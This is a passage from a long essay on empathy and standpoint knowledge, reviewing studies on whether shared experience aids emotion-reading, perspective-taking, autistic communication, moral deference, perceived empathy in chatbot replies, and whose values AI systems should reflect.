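Israelashvili and colleagues reported recruiting 803 participants online in the United States. In Study 1, 207 people watched videos of young women, each talking for two or three minutes about a real experience, such as fighting with a parent or finding signs that a partner was cheating. The researchers told half the participants to imagine how the speaker felt and the other half to imagine how they would feel in her place. After each video, participants rated the speaker's emotions and then rated their own familiarity with her experience from 0 to 6.

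Among people who imagined the speaker's feelings, greater similarity went with lower accuracy (coefficient −0.45). A viewer whose similarity score was one standard deviation above average, or about 1.3 points higher on the scale, tended to be 0.45 of a standard deviation less accurate, which is about two extra points of error in total across the ten emotions. Among people who imagined themselves in the speaker's place, similarity made no difference to accuracy.

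Study 2, with 201 people and one new video, gave a coefficient of −0.49, again only for those who imagined the speaker's feelings. In Study 3 the researchers used new speakers, one of whom had a sick parent, and added a group with no instructions. The coefficient for these 207 people was −0.43, and this time the instructions did not affect it. Study 4, with 187 people and the same videos as Study 3, gave −0.32. The researchers registered their plans for the last two studies in advance, which makes it less likely that they chose an analysis to suit the result.

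The researchers did not assign participants to experiences such as having a cheating partner or a sick parent. Participants judged the similarity themselves, and the researchers never checked how alike the experiences really were. In the first two studies, the question also counted things that had happened to "someone I know", so a woman whose flatmate's boyfriend had cheated could give the same answer as a woman whose own boyfriend had. In Studies 3 and 4, the researchers asked only about first-hand experience and found the same pattern, so second-hand experience cannot explain it.

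Some people also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. Such a person would rate the experience as very familiar and the speaker's emotions as strong. Since the speakers mostly felt some of the ten emotions only weakly, she would get a poor accuracy score. Her high familiarity rating and her inaccuracy would then both come from this habit, not from her past. People who clicked at random could have produced a similar pattern in the first two studies, where average familiarity was well below the middle of the scale. This is less plausible for the last two, where the average was close to the middle and the researchers removed people who rushed or failed attention checks.

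*Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* reports a smaller laboratory study in which 77 young women watched one video of another woman telling an emotional story from her life. They watched it a second time and used a slider to track how positive or negative she felt as she spoke. Among the participants whose data could be used, the 31 who said that something similar had happened to them tracked her feelings less accurately than the 41 who said it had not. A habit of choosing high numbers cannot easily explain this difference, because the study scored accuracy as a correlation, which ignores how high the ratings are overall.

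The viewers also retold the story from memory, and the researchers checked each version against a list of 66 facts. Women with a similar experience got about three fewer right than women without one, perhaps because they were thinking about their own story instead of listening to the speaker's. Women who usually paid more attention to the present moment judged the speaker's feelings better, but only if they had no similar experience.

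This was a single story, and the differences were barely statistically significant. The evidence from these studies is too weak to conclude that having been through something makes people worse at reading others. There is stronger evidence that it does not make them better, at least when they watch a stranger talk about a bad time, because three research teams using different methods looked for an advantage and found none.

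### Distress and forgetting

In Study 4, Israelashvili and colleagues examined why similar experience might impair understanding. After each video, they asked participants about their own feelings. Feeling uneasy, upset, overwhelmed or distressed counted as personal distress, and feeling sympathetic, compassionate, moved or concerned counted as empathic concern. Participants with similar experiences reported more of both.

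The researchers then used a statistical model to divide the total coefficient of −0.32 into −0.19 attributed to distress, +0.06 attributed to concern, and −0.19 left unexplained. On this account, a man who hears a woman describe her father's illness remembers his own father's, becomes upset, and listens less closely. He also cares more about her, which helps a little. Israelashvili and colleagues suggest that similar experience might improve accuracy in people who can keep from reliving their distress. The division is tentative, however, because they measured distress rather than causing it, and someone who chooses high numbers for everything would also report more distress.

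Study 2 provides better evidence that thinking about one's own feelings makes it harder to judge someone else's, because the researchers controlled who did so. They asked half the participants to say how they would feel in the speaker's situation before rating her emotions. These participants rated her emotions as more intense than the others did, and their ratings were about 1.3 points less accurate. If Tom begins by recalling how he felt at the foot of the station stairs, he may overestimate how strongly Joan feels the same way.

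*Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* cites work by Ruttan and colleagues from 2015 on people who have come through a struggle. Because the emotional impact of an experience fades, these people may underestimate how distressed they once were and judge those now in the same trouble more harshly. This fits Atiq and Duncan's claim that people soon lose some of their detailed knowledge of how an experience felt.

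This seems to conflict with the finding that new mothers showed other new mothers more concern, but those viewers had only just given birth and had had little time to forget. Tom is still on crutches when he speaks to Joan, and he may be as sympathetic as he will ever be. In two years, if a colleague with a broken ankle asks to work from home, Tom might think that he managed perfectly well himself.

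### Imagining and asking

People can also try to understand someone by imagining being in her place, whether or not they have had a similar experience. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reported 25 experiments on whether this works. Some participants guessed emotions from photographs of faces or bodies, or tried to tell fake smiles from real ones. Others predicted which activities, jokes or opinions a stranger or their own partner would like. In each experiment, the researchers compared a group told to imagine being the other person with a group given no such instruction.

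The instruction to take another person's perspective did not improve accuracy, although about two thirds of the 336 people in a separate survey expected it to. Over all 25 experiments, people who received it were less accurate by 0.23 of a standard deviation. This difference is small and varied a good deal between experiments, so it is safer to say that the instruction failed to help than that it did harm. In the first 15 experiments, participants who received the instruction reported trying harder than the other group to take the person's perspective, so they had not simply ignored it. Israelashvili and colleagues also found that telling people to imagine the speaker's feelings made them no more accurate overall.

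The instruction to take another person's perspective did reduce one kind of mistake. In one task, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play, and her sister moves it to a red one. People who know where the violin is now tend to overestimate the chance that Vicki will look for it there. Those who had just tried to take Vicki's perspective overestimated it less. But setting aside their own view makes people more accurate only if they have something better to replace it with. Eyal and colleagues mention an older experiment in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them.

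These results do not show that imagination is useless, because people in the comparison groups were also guessing what was in someone else's mind and probably used some imagination to do it. The researchers also did not test anything like Kind's imaginative scaffolding, which takes longer than following a short instruction and works better if the other person can correct mistakes.

The last experiment tested how well people could predict their partner's opinions, using 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner rated her agreement with 20 statements on a seven-point scale, and the other predicted her ratings. Those who used any method they liked predicted 4.9 ratings exactly, on average. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were living it, got 4.0 right. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner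 about all the statements got 8.6 right, though they still had to turn spoken answers into numbers.

People who had asked their partner did better on the test because they had heard most of the answers. Surprisingly, they hardly noticed their advantage, so people's confidence was almost no guide to which method had worked. Those who had asked thought they had predicted about 15 ratings correctly, while those who had imagined their partner's day thought they had predicted between 13 and 14.

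Some people asked their partner about only half of the statements. They improved on those but did no better than anyone else on the rest. Eyal and colleagues expected this because they had chosen opinions that had little to do with each other. So asking Joan how she feels about the lift may not tell Tom how she feels about working from home.

Direct experience did improve accuracy in an earlier experiment by Zhou, Majka and Epley, which Eyal and colleagues describe. Participants guessed how a woman had reacted to a series of emotionally powerful pictures. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate than those who watched a video of her face. This is evidence that shared experience helps, but these participants had seen exactly the same pictures as she had, while viewers in the studies of similar experience relied on a memory of something that had happened to them in other circumstances.

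Tom's case looks more like the second kind, even when he and Joan are waiting at the same broken lift. Eyal and colleagues warn that copying a situation may mislead, as when a sighted person walks around a room blindfolded to learn about lifelong blindness. They cite a study by Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, which found that simulating disabilities lowered people's judgments of how capable disabled people are.

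### Autistic and non-autistic people

People in almost any social position can discover that a partner has cheated. Being autistic is more like a social position, because it lasts for life and often affects how other people treat someone. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* that non-autistic people quickly form bad impressions of autistic people based on their social behaviour and are then reluctant to spend time with them.

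Psychologists have often tested how well autistic people read others and treated mistakes as signs of a deficit. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that the difficulty is mutual, since non-autistic people may find autistic people just as hard to read. He called this the double empathy problem. *The social self* quotes a definition of it as a breakdown in mutual understanding that can happen between any two people but is more likely between people of very different dispositions. If this is right, autistic people should understand each other better than outsiders understand them.

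Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, tested the part of the hypothesis about non-autistic people. In their study, 81 people from the general population watched videos of two autistic and two non-autistic people describing emotional events, without being told who was autistic. Viewers continuously rated how strongly each narrator felt the emotion. Their ratings matched the narrators' own ratings less well when the narrator was autistic, mainly for happiness and sadness. For happiness, the average correlation was 0.78 with autistic narrators and 0.87 with non-autistic narrators. There was no clear difference for anger or fear.

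The study had only two narrators of each kind, so the gap could have come from something else about those four people. Viewers who scored higher on a questionnaire about autistic traits were no better than others at judging the autistic narrators. This counts slightly against the idea that similarity helps, but most of these viewers were probably not autistic, so it is weak evidence about how well autistic people understand each other. Cheang and colleagues also describe earlier work in which autistic observers were as bad as non-autistic ones at recognizing autistic people's expressions in photographs.

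Crompton's first experiment on the subject had seemed to support both halves of the hypothesis. She and her colleagues had 72 people pass a story along lines, as in the children's game of telephone. Some lines had only autistic people, some had only non-autistic people, and some had both. The mixed lines lost details faster than the others, and the autistic lines did as well as the non-autistic ones.

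In 2025, Crompton and colleagues published a much larger version of the experiment. The journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data. There were 311 participants, 154 of them autistic, in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. The first person in each line of six watched a video of a man telling the story. Each person then retold it to the next, and the researchers counted how many of 30 details survived. Each line also passed on a factual passage in the same way.

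Every kind of line lost many details, but the mixed lines did no worse than the rest. For the fictional story, the data were about 8 times as likely if the make-up of the line did not matter as if it did, and for the factual passage they were 125 times as likely. The result also challenges the older view that autistic people are generally poor at communicating, although autistic lines lost details of the fictional story a little faster than non-autistic ones.

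Participants also rated their rapport (how well they got on) on a scale that went up to 500. Storytellers in non-autistic lines gave ratings about 35 points higher than those in mixed or autistic lines. The researchers had predicted that ratings would also be higher in autistic lines than in mixed ones, but the difference was negligible. Ratings also tended to be higher when participants knew in advance who was autistic, by about 20 points for listeners.

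Crompton and colleagues think the mixed lines may have done better than in the first experiment because the new participants varied more in age, ethnicity and intelligence. Two autistic people can differ in so many other ways that sharing a diagnosis helps them little. The researchers also suggest that some younger autistic participants may have worked hard to hide their autism, which could help in a short conversation but be exhausting over a working life.

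The large experiment is therefore good evidence that autistic and non-autistic people pass on facts to each other as well as they do within their own group, at least when they are talkative and mostly intelligent adults. But someone can repeat a story about a funeral accurately without noticing that the person telling it is close to tears. Cheang and colleagues measured something closer to empathy, though with far fewer narrators, and it is still unclear whether autistic people have an advantage in reading each other's feelings.

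Other differences between people may matter less than one would expect. *Social Understanding beyond the Familiar* describes two neighbours on their way to the bus stop. One notices street signs and painted houses, while the other, who is visually impaired, notices the texture of the pavement and the smell of the bakery. The paper nevertheless reports that differences in eyesight did not hinder empathy or the ability to work out what other people think.

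### What a score cannot tell

A viewer can get a perfect score without knowing what the speaker's experience is like. If Joan rates her anger at 4 and Tom guesses 4, he is right about its strength, but he may have no idea what it is like to be angry about the same lift for the third time that month, knowing there will be a fourth. Peter, who also uses a wheelchair, might know that feeling well but guess 6 because the same situation makes him furious. By Cath's standards, he could have gold knowledge of the experience and still score worse than someone who had only read about it.

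Joan's own rating may also be wrong. In Israelashvili and colleagues' Study 1, the speakers rated their emotions about a year after making the videos, and Study 2 reused most of those videos. The speakers in the new videos for Studies 3 and 4 rated themselves straight away. A person might be embarrassed to admit to feeling guilt or rage on a form that strangers will use. The researchers acknowledge that speakers can misjudge themselves, but argue that how someone says she felt may matter more than any outside standard.

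The scores are even less relevant to what standpoint theorists claim. The inversion thesis is only about knowing how a disadvantage works, so it could be true even if disadvantaged people were no better than anyone else at guessing how a stranger feels about her parents. A woman may have learned over twenty years which managers pass over wheelchair users for promotion, without being able to tell whether Joan is more worried than disappointed this morning. Someone who has been through one similar event may not have either kind of knowledge.

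The experiments on similar experience also leave out race and class. In the slider study, 71 of the 77 viewers were white, and the researchers did not compare viewers from different groups. Crompton and colleagues cite earlier work in which people of the same gender or ethnicity learned better from each other or got on better. Their own lines mixed genders and ethnicities, so they could not test whether matching people on either would have helped.

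Researchers could test Walter and Mossner's claim about harassment more directly. They could film dozens of ambiguous remarks at work, ask the woman addressed in each how she had taken it, and have other people guess her answer. The guessers would be women who had experienced harassment, men who had not, and similar men who had first practised on other clips, learning after each one how the woman had felt. If the women did better than the untrained men, that would support only the weak version of the inversion thesis. Comparing the women with the men who had practised, using clips new to both groups, would be more informative.

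## When saying "I know how you feel" is wrong, and when to defer

Suppose Tom had done well in every one of these experiments and could guess almost exactly how Joan felt about the lift. She might still resent hearing him say that he knows how she feels. A claim of empathy can wrong the person who hears it even when it is true. People who object to such claims do not always say whether they think the claim is false or think it wrongs the hearer.

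Kind explains how saying "I know how you feel" can wrong someone even when it is true. It may seem to rob her of her dignity and of the sense that her experience is her own. It also tends to change the subject. Tom tells Joan that he knows how she feels and mentions his ankle as proof, and soon she is asking him about physiotherapy while she misses the start of her meeting. Kind compares this to narcissism. She adds that the remark can be just as unwelcome from someone who has had the same experience, so Joan's friend Peter, who also uses a wheelchair, could make the same mistake.

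Sometimes people are glad to hear "I know how you feel." Kind cites Adam Smith's observation that nothing pleases us more than finding that others share our feelings. A widow may join a bereavement group partly in the hope of hearing those words. But she chose to be in the group and has probably told her story first, whereas Joan was only waiting for a lift.

### Hector and Anita

Hector's father has died in a car accident. An acquaintance, Anita, tells Hector that she knows just how he feels, and he answers angrily that she doesn't, because no one can know how anyone else feels. The philosopher Ramsey McNabb, in *The Paradox of Empathy*, argues that Hector's answer undermines itself. If no one can know how another person feels, Hector can't know how Anita feels, so he can't know that she doesn't know how he feels.

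The last step does not follow. A man can be sure that a stranger doesn't know his PIN without knowing what the stranger is thinking. Similarly, if Hector had good grounds for believing that nobody knows how anyone else feels, he could apply this rule to Anita without knowing what she is thinking. He would contradict himself only if he held the broader rule that nobody can know anything about another person's mind, since what Anita knows is part of her mind. McNabb does seem to mean the broader rule, because he says he is treating thoughts and feelings alike.

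The same ambiguity appears in a much older story that accompanies McNabb's article, taken from the *Chuang-tzu*, a classic of Chinese philosophy. The sage Chuang-tzu looks down from a bridge and remarks that the minnows are happy. His friend Hui Shih, a logician, asks how he can know that, since he is not a fish. Chuang-tzu asks in return how Hui Shih, who is not Chuang-tzu, can know what Chuang-tzu doesn't know. Hui Shih agrees that he doesn't know about Chuang-tzu, and says that by the same reasoning Chuang-tzu doesn't know about the fish. Hui Shih is consistent if he means only that he can't tell how his friend feels.

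McNabb has a stronger argument when he asks what evidence Hector has. Hector might mean that Anita doesn't know *exactly* how he feels. McNabb thinks Hector could not prove even this, and that it would hardly matter, because she could answer that she understands well enough. If Hector means that she doesn't understand well enough, he has to find an important difference between what he feels and what she thinks he feels. McNabb believes Hector would have to see into her mind to find one, and concludes that Hector is in a worse position than she is.

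But he can compare what Anita says with what he feels. If she says he must miss his father terribly when he mostly feels relief, he knows she has misunderstood him. It is usually easier for the listener to show that a claim of empathy is false than for the speaker to show that it is true, because one serious mistake is enough to disprove it and the listener usually knows his own feelings better than the speaker does.

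McNabb allows an exception when someone lacks a crucial fact. Suppose Hector's father sexually abused him as a child and Hector has never told Anita. Then he can reasonably doubt that she knows how he feels. McNabb thinks this is the only kind of case in which it makes sense to say that someone could not know, and that once everyone has the facts, the uniqueness of a person's experience alone doesn't prevent others from knowing how that person feels. This goes too far, because Anita might know about the abuse and still assume that a son forgives everything at a funeral. McNabb himself mentions that privileged people may underestimate the importance of facts they already have.

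Joan therefore has a strong case if her "No, you don't" means that Tom has left something out, such as the twenty years before this morning, but a weaker one if she means that nobody who can walk could ever understand any of her experience.

### The case for restraint

Some philosophers believe that the fault begins before anyone says "I know how you feel," when one person tries to imagine another's life. Laurence Thomas wrote that it would be "moral hubris of the worst sort" for someone to think he could grasp a Holocaust survivor's experiences by imagining himself in the survivor's place. Iris Marion Young recommended humility. She thought a person should start by assuming that she can't see things from the other's perspective, then listen to find out how far their experiences are alike. Someone who assumes that she already understands has less reason to listen and is likely to become defensive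 when corrected. Elizabeth Spelman thought imagination was especially dangerous when a member of an oppressor group uses it to learn about the people that group oppresses. She wrote that anyone who relies only on imagination will never come to know the other person or her world.

Kind turns this shared worry into what she calls the Epistemic Arrogance argument.

1. Trying to imagine experiences vastly different from one's own shows a kind of arrogance about what one can know.
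2. This kind of arrogance is morally wrong.
3. So people should not try to imagine experiences vastly different from their own.

As with the charge of insensitivity, the conclusion is only that people *should not* do this, not that they *cannot*. To show that Tom cannot understand her life, Joan needs a different argument.

Kind looks for an argument based on arrogance in Spelman's remarks. One candidate is that imagination helps people understand only lives they already know a lot about, and that there is no other way to learn about vastly different lives. This repeats the "Too Big a Gulf" argument, with the same weaknesses, and doesn't depend on arrogance. Spelman's word "only" also suggests that people can learn about each other in some other way, and both she and Young think people should listen to each other.

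Kind mainly objects to the first premise. She thinks it treats listening and imagining as alternatives, when people can do both and usually should. Joan describes her morning, and as Tom tries to picture it, he notices that he doesn't know how she gets into the building when the front door is locked, so he asks. Kind suspects that people who imagine other lives well do so partly because they listen well.

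She is right that the two can work together, but they may not usually do so. Young worried about what happens once someone feels that he understands. In the experiment with couples, those who imagined their partner's day did far worse than those who asked questions, yet were almost as confident. Evidently, people can imagine wrongly without noticing. Tom would do better to ask Joan first, then imagine her morning, and then tell her what he has pictured, since it would be arrogant not to let her correct it.

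Young's advice is also easier to accept in its milder form. In the passage Kind quotes, Young first speaks of assuming that one *cannot* see things from the other person's perspective, then of assuming that there are *aspects* one does not understand. The milder assumption is true of nearly everyone and gives Tom plenty of reason to listen. If he took the stronger one literally, he might decide that listening was hopeless, which would give him the excuse for silence that Tilton objects to.

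It may also be right to hold back after you have understood someone's experience. Kind gives the example of a friend who makes a good point about politics. If you later repeat it in company before she can, she may be annoyed even though you give her full credit, because it was her point and she wanted to make it. Tom treats Joan the same way if he explains the trouble with the lift to a committee while she sits next to him, even if he does so fluently and correctly. If she is on holiday and has asked him to speak for her, he does nothing wrong by giving the same speech.

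### How far to defer

Thomas recommends moral deference. He wants the listener to let another person finish and accept her account over his own, but also to notice the details of what she says and the feelings she expresses, to understand what she risks by speaking, and to be moved by it. He thinks it is wrong to discount what members of a disadvantaged group say about their lives simply because it doesn't match what the listener had imagined. Kind draws attention to the word "simply", which leaves room for discounting someone's account for better reasons.

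In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams give the most careful defence of deference. They imagine a restaurant owner who has marked an all-gender toilet with a mermaid or an alien. A non-binary acquaintance tells her, without explaining why, that such signs are harmful, however kindly meant, and that she should take hers down. Pearlman and Williams argue that the owner ought to believe this and act on it unless she has a strong enough reason not to.

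They set three conditions for deferring. The owner must have good reason to think that the speaker knows more about the matter than she does, she must have no good reason to think that the claim is false, and the speaker must deserve her trust on this subject. People often defer in this way. A man whose waste disposal unit has broken believes the plumber who blames artichoke leaves, without first learning plumbing himself. The owner also has a moral reason to believe the acquaintance about the sign. People have often ignored what members of marginalized groups say about their own lives, and refusing to believe the acquaintance would add to that long history of disrespect. The owner could ask for an explanation, but the acquaintance may be tired of giving it.

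Pearlman and Williams also separate believing what someone says from acting on it. They describe a game in which one player has to disarm a digital bomb while teammates read him instructions from a manual, which they have often misread. With two seconds left, they tell him to press the red button. He has little reason to believe them, but pressing it is still his best option. Similarly, an owner who can't see what is wrong with a mermaid sign can take it down anyway. If the acquaintance is mistaken, the owner has lost a joke, and if not, she has stopped hurting some of her customers.

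The distinction also helps with harder cases. Suppose a friend who once lied about a related matter tells you that a teacher molested her at school. Pearlman and Williams think you may not have good enough grounds to believe her, but that you should still comfort her and warn her if the film you have chosen contains sexual violence. Doing so causes almost no harm if her story is untrue. Reporting the teacher to his employer as a proven abuser could cause much more, and their argument doesn't require it.

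But their example of the sign combines several claims. The acquaintance might say that the mermaid made them feel like a joke, that such signs harm non-binary people in general, or that the owner should take this one down. Nobody is better placed than the acquaintance to make the first claim. The second is about many other people, some of whom may like mermaids, and the third also depends on what the owner could put up instead. The acquaintance deserves a hearing on all three, but has less authority on the second and third.

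Pearlman and Williams accept part of this. If someone's testimony conflicts with their group's consensus, they think the listener should suspend belief, or at most go along with the consensus. Their example is a gay man who says that gay people should resist their desires, perhaps because he has absorbed other people's contempt. If members of the group disagree and seem equally trustworthy, the listener no longer has a duty to defer to any one of them, and has to investigate or use her own judgement.

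But the owner can discover a consensus or a disagreement only by asking around, and they also say that someone who truly defers regards the question as settled and stops checking with others. They try to reconcile these demands by letting her read further out of curiosity, as long as she believes the speaker in the meantime and isn't trying to prove the speaker wrong. This is polite, but it is less clear that it is good inquiry, since she may find out that the speaker is wrong only if she is willing to look.

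### Who is in the room

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts that disadvantaged people have some advantages in knowledge, but objects to how people apply this idea. He describes a conversation with Helen, a freelance journalist who had abandoned an article because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. She offered him her notes so that he could write it instead. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor, and the article was about people in a kind of poor neighbourhood where he had never lived. Like Helen, he lacked the experience she was trying to defer to.

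He thinks this was no accident. American immigration law has favoured skilled workers since 1965, and his parents qualified. That helps explain the money he grew up with, the advanced classes he took at school and eventually his university post. So the same advantages that separated him from the people in Helen's article put him in a position to receive offers on their behalf. If he had grown up among them, he writes, he and Helen would probably never have been on the phone.

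The people most affected by an injustice are more likely than others to be in prison, out of work or without an internet connection, and so less likely to be in the room where important decisions are made. If everyone there defers to whichever member of the affected group is present, the group's most advantaged members gain control of its agenda, which Táíwò calls "elite capture". He also suspects that deference can be a form of cowardice, because it lets people avoid their share of responsibility for a decision.

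He grants that deference is often better than what it replaced, and that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else present. He also sees why people who are used to being ignored would welcome it. But he doubts that suffering reliably teaches anyone much, and he seldom thinks of his own traumatic experiences as educational.

Pearlman and Williams reply that a listener should believe a well-off Black colleague about the discrimination she has faced at work without assuming that she speaks for all Black people. They add that the listener has a duty to seek out others. They also argue that trauma alone is no reason to doubt someone's word, since courts and historians would then have to dismiss most refugees' testimony. These are good replies about what an individual should believe, but Pearlman and Williams admit that their account does not address Táíwò's main concern, which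 was how people gain access to the settings where they can be heard.

Táíwò's alternative is to build better rooms. In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents reported that it was discoloured and had an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency insisted that the water was safe, and later produced a report that kept the lead figures within legal limits by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents began working with scientists, who tested the water in their laboratories using sampling kits that residents had distributed to their neighbours, and the poisoning became a national scandal. According to Táíwò, residents needed the lead out of their water, not someone to understand what being poisoned felt like.

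Flint is not a clear case against deference, though. If officials had deferred to the residents in the spring of 2014, at least enough to act as though the residents might be right, they would have tested the water honestly and perhaps changed the supply. The residents knew that something was wrong before the agency would admit it, but they needed a laboratory to find out how much lead the water contained, because they could not tell from its colour and smell.

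Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a blog post about how to conduct inquiry, offers a way to use disadvantaged people's knowledge without simply adopting their conclusions. Suppose someone wants to know whether a remark was a racial slight and can ask one of two people. All she knows about them is that one belongs to an oppressed group. She should ask that person, who probably has the extra evidence and motive that standpoint theorists describe and knows others who have compared their experiences. But group membership is only a rough sign of these advantages. If she learns that this person grew up in a country where his race was no disadvantage and arrived last month, she should give more weight to what she knows about his experience than to his race.

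This method would usually lead her to the same people as deference would, but she would ask them for evidence, such as what happened, how often and to whom, and draw her own conclusion from it. The post leaves open whether there are moral reasons to go further and defer almost completely.

Tom and Joan's employer can afford either a new lift or a ramp at the front door, and needs both approaches to choose between them. Joan says the lift gives her more trouble. Tom had guessed that the door did, and he should accept that he was wrong, because Joan knows what makes her late. But the lift may not be the bigger problem for disabled people in general. Joan might come in through the loading bay and have stopped minding long ago. A wheelchair user who came for an interview last year, saw the steps and went home isn't on the staff, so nobody has asked her. The employer could write to applicants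 who withdrew, and might learn something that neither Tom nor Joan knows. If there were no time for that, it would be much more sensible to act on Joan's word than on Tom's guess.

### When a chatbot claims to understand

A chatbot may reply to a complaint with "I understand how you feel". As with Tom, whether the sentence is false depends on what "understand" means. A language model can often name the feeling that a message expresses, which is at least part of what psychologists call cognitive empathy. But "understand" can also mean sharing the feeling or caring about the person. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, take the view that AI has no emotional experience, so it can neither share a person's feelings nor genuinely want to relieve her suffering. If they are right, the sentence is false in both of these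 senses.

They also describe a rival view that the distinction between real and fake empathy is unhelpful, and that what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted. This view may help to decide whether saying "I know how you feel" wrongs anyone, but comforting someone doesn't make the sentence true, since false statements can also comfort.

Most experiments on the subject compare how people rate replies from humans and from language models, and many also vary who people believe wrote them. In 2025 Rubin and colleagues published nine studies with 6,282 participants. According to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, people rated identical AI-generated replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, add that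 the AI label mainly lowered ratings of how much the writer shared the person's feelings and cared about them. Participants who could choose between an immediate AI reply and a delayed human one were willing to wait much longer for the human.

Festor and colleagues found a weaker effect in two experiments. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be about to end, half written by people and half by the language model GPT-4, and chose those that earlier readers had found most human. Each participant rated five of them from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, with 641 people in the final sample, some participants were told that humans had written the advice, some that AI had, and the rest nothing about its source. The real source mattered more than the label. GPT-4's texts averaged 4.08 for how well the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state, compared with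 3.56 for the human texts. They averaged 4.23 for how motivated the author seemed to engage with the friend empathetically, compared with 3.92. The labels made no reliable difference, but 288 of the original 931 participants could not correctly recall their instructions, so many people may not have paid much attention to the labels.

The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page. GPT-4's texts again scored higher on detecting feelings and on motivation. This time readers rated texts with an AI label lower on overall quality (3.60 against 3.91) and on whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations (3.08 against 3.41). These readers were judging advice to somebody else. People who have just described their own troubles, as Rubin's participants did, may care more about who is answering.

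*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with physicians' answers on an online forum. The chatbot's answers scored 3.25 for empathy, and the physicians' scored 2.60. Readers also gave higher scores to answers they believed a physician had written, so the highest ratings went to chatbot answers that the researchers had attributed to physicians. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment that found similar opposing effects of who wrote a reply and who people believed wrote it. When the researchers told people truthfully who had written each reply, human and AI replies made them feel equally heard.

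Wenger and colleagues used only truthful labels. Participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and each time picked a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". The 152 people in the first study chose the human deck 57 per cent of the time, and the 196 and 195 students in the next two chose it 58 and 62 per cent of the time. Yet participants rated the AI replies higher, by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies. Undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies in those two studies, so part of the gap may reflect their inexperience. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points in the third study, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other people whose replies the researchers had selected for quality.

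People may choose a human because they want something the ratings don't measure. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, and most thought the real difference was that humans resonate with someone and care about them. Some said the chatbot offered a mixture of many people's experiences but had no life of its own to draw on.

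All of these ratings measure perceived empathy. If the same reply scores higher under a human label, the model's understanding can't explain the difference, because the reply and the model were the same in both cases. A high score also doesn't mean that readers have detected something about the author. Festor's participants rated texts with an AI label slightly above the middle of the scale, on average, for how much the author seemed to experience "similar emotions or situations", although GPT-4 has presumably never been through a break-up. In the first study by Wenger and colleagues, people who knew which replies were AI-generated thought more effort had gone into those than into the human ones. They were probably responding to how full and careful the text was.

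In the first three of those studies, the model also had nobody in particular to understand. ChatGPT had generated the replies in advance for imaginary situations, so a participant who felt comforted was much like someone who finds the right words on a condolence card. In a fourth study by Wenger and colleagues, 148 people described situations from their own lives. A reply to a real situation can at least be right or wrong about the person, but participants still rated how the reply came across and how it made them feel. Even among people, someone can feel better understood without being better understood, as the new mothers did with women whose guesses about them were no more accurate.

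Researchers could use Ickes's method to test a model's accuracy directly, by having the model guess people's feelings from a transcript or film. As with Tom, even a perfect score would not show that the model knows what those feelings are like.

It is harder to say whether the sentence wrongs the person who reads it. Unlike Tom, a chatbot has no ankle of its own to talk about, so it is less likely to turn the conversation to itself. But users disagree about the words. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one participant found the "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another thought a message felt kind despite knowing that it was automated. Still, a person can know that she is talking to a machine and half forget it. One person interviewed about privacy said that you can "fake yourself into believing that they really do have empathy" because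 it is comforting.

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by training a chatbot to acknowledge distress without claiming to share or understand it. If Joan types that the lift is broken again and she has a meeting on the fourth floor in ten minutes, a useful reply might be an offer to help her ask her colleagues to move the meeting downstairs.

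## From social position to whose values AI systems should reflect

When Joan's lift breaks and she asks a chatbot for help, the reply depends on somebody's idea of what would help or hurt her. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions or values. They often speak of aligning systems with "the values of humanity", but *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that this phrase gives developers almost no guidance. If it means the specific preferences that everyone shares, there are effectively none, because people want conflicting things. If it means ideals such as fairness and welfare, they are too general to determine what a chatbot should write.

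This dilemma has exceptions, since nearly everyone would agree on the specific rule that a chatbot shouldn't help a man poison his neighbour. But it fits most disputes about how a chatbot should treat people, and in those disputes a developer has to rely on some people's judgements more than others'. Standpoint theory might seem to settle whose judgements to rely on. If disadvantaged people know more about disadvantage, perhaps their values should determine how AI systems treat it.

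### From knowing about a harm to deciding what to do

The argument below is a reconstruction. It joins the inversion thesis to a plain claim about how to write rules.

1. Good rules for an AI system depend partly on knowing what harms people.
2. People whose social position exposes them to a harm tend to know more than others about how some such harms work.
3. People who write rules should use the best knowledge they can reasonably get.
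4. So they should seek the judgements of people exposed to those harms.

The conclusion is modest and doesn't require any theory about power. A company that makes stairlifts, for example, would be foolish not to ask the people who use them. The word "reasonably" also limits the conclusion, because a developer can fairly spend less on consulting people about a chatbot that recommends films than about one that advises on disability benefits.

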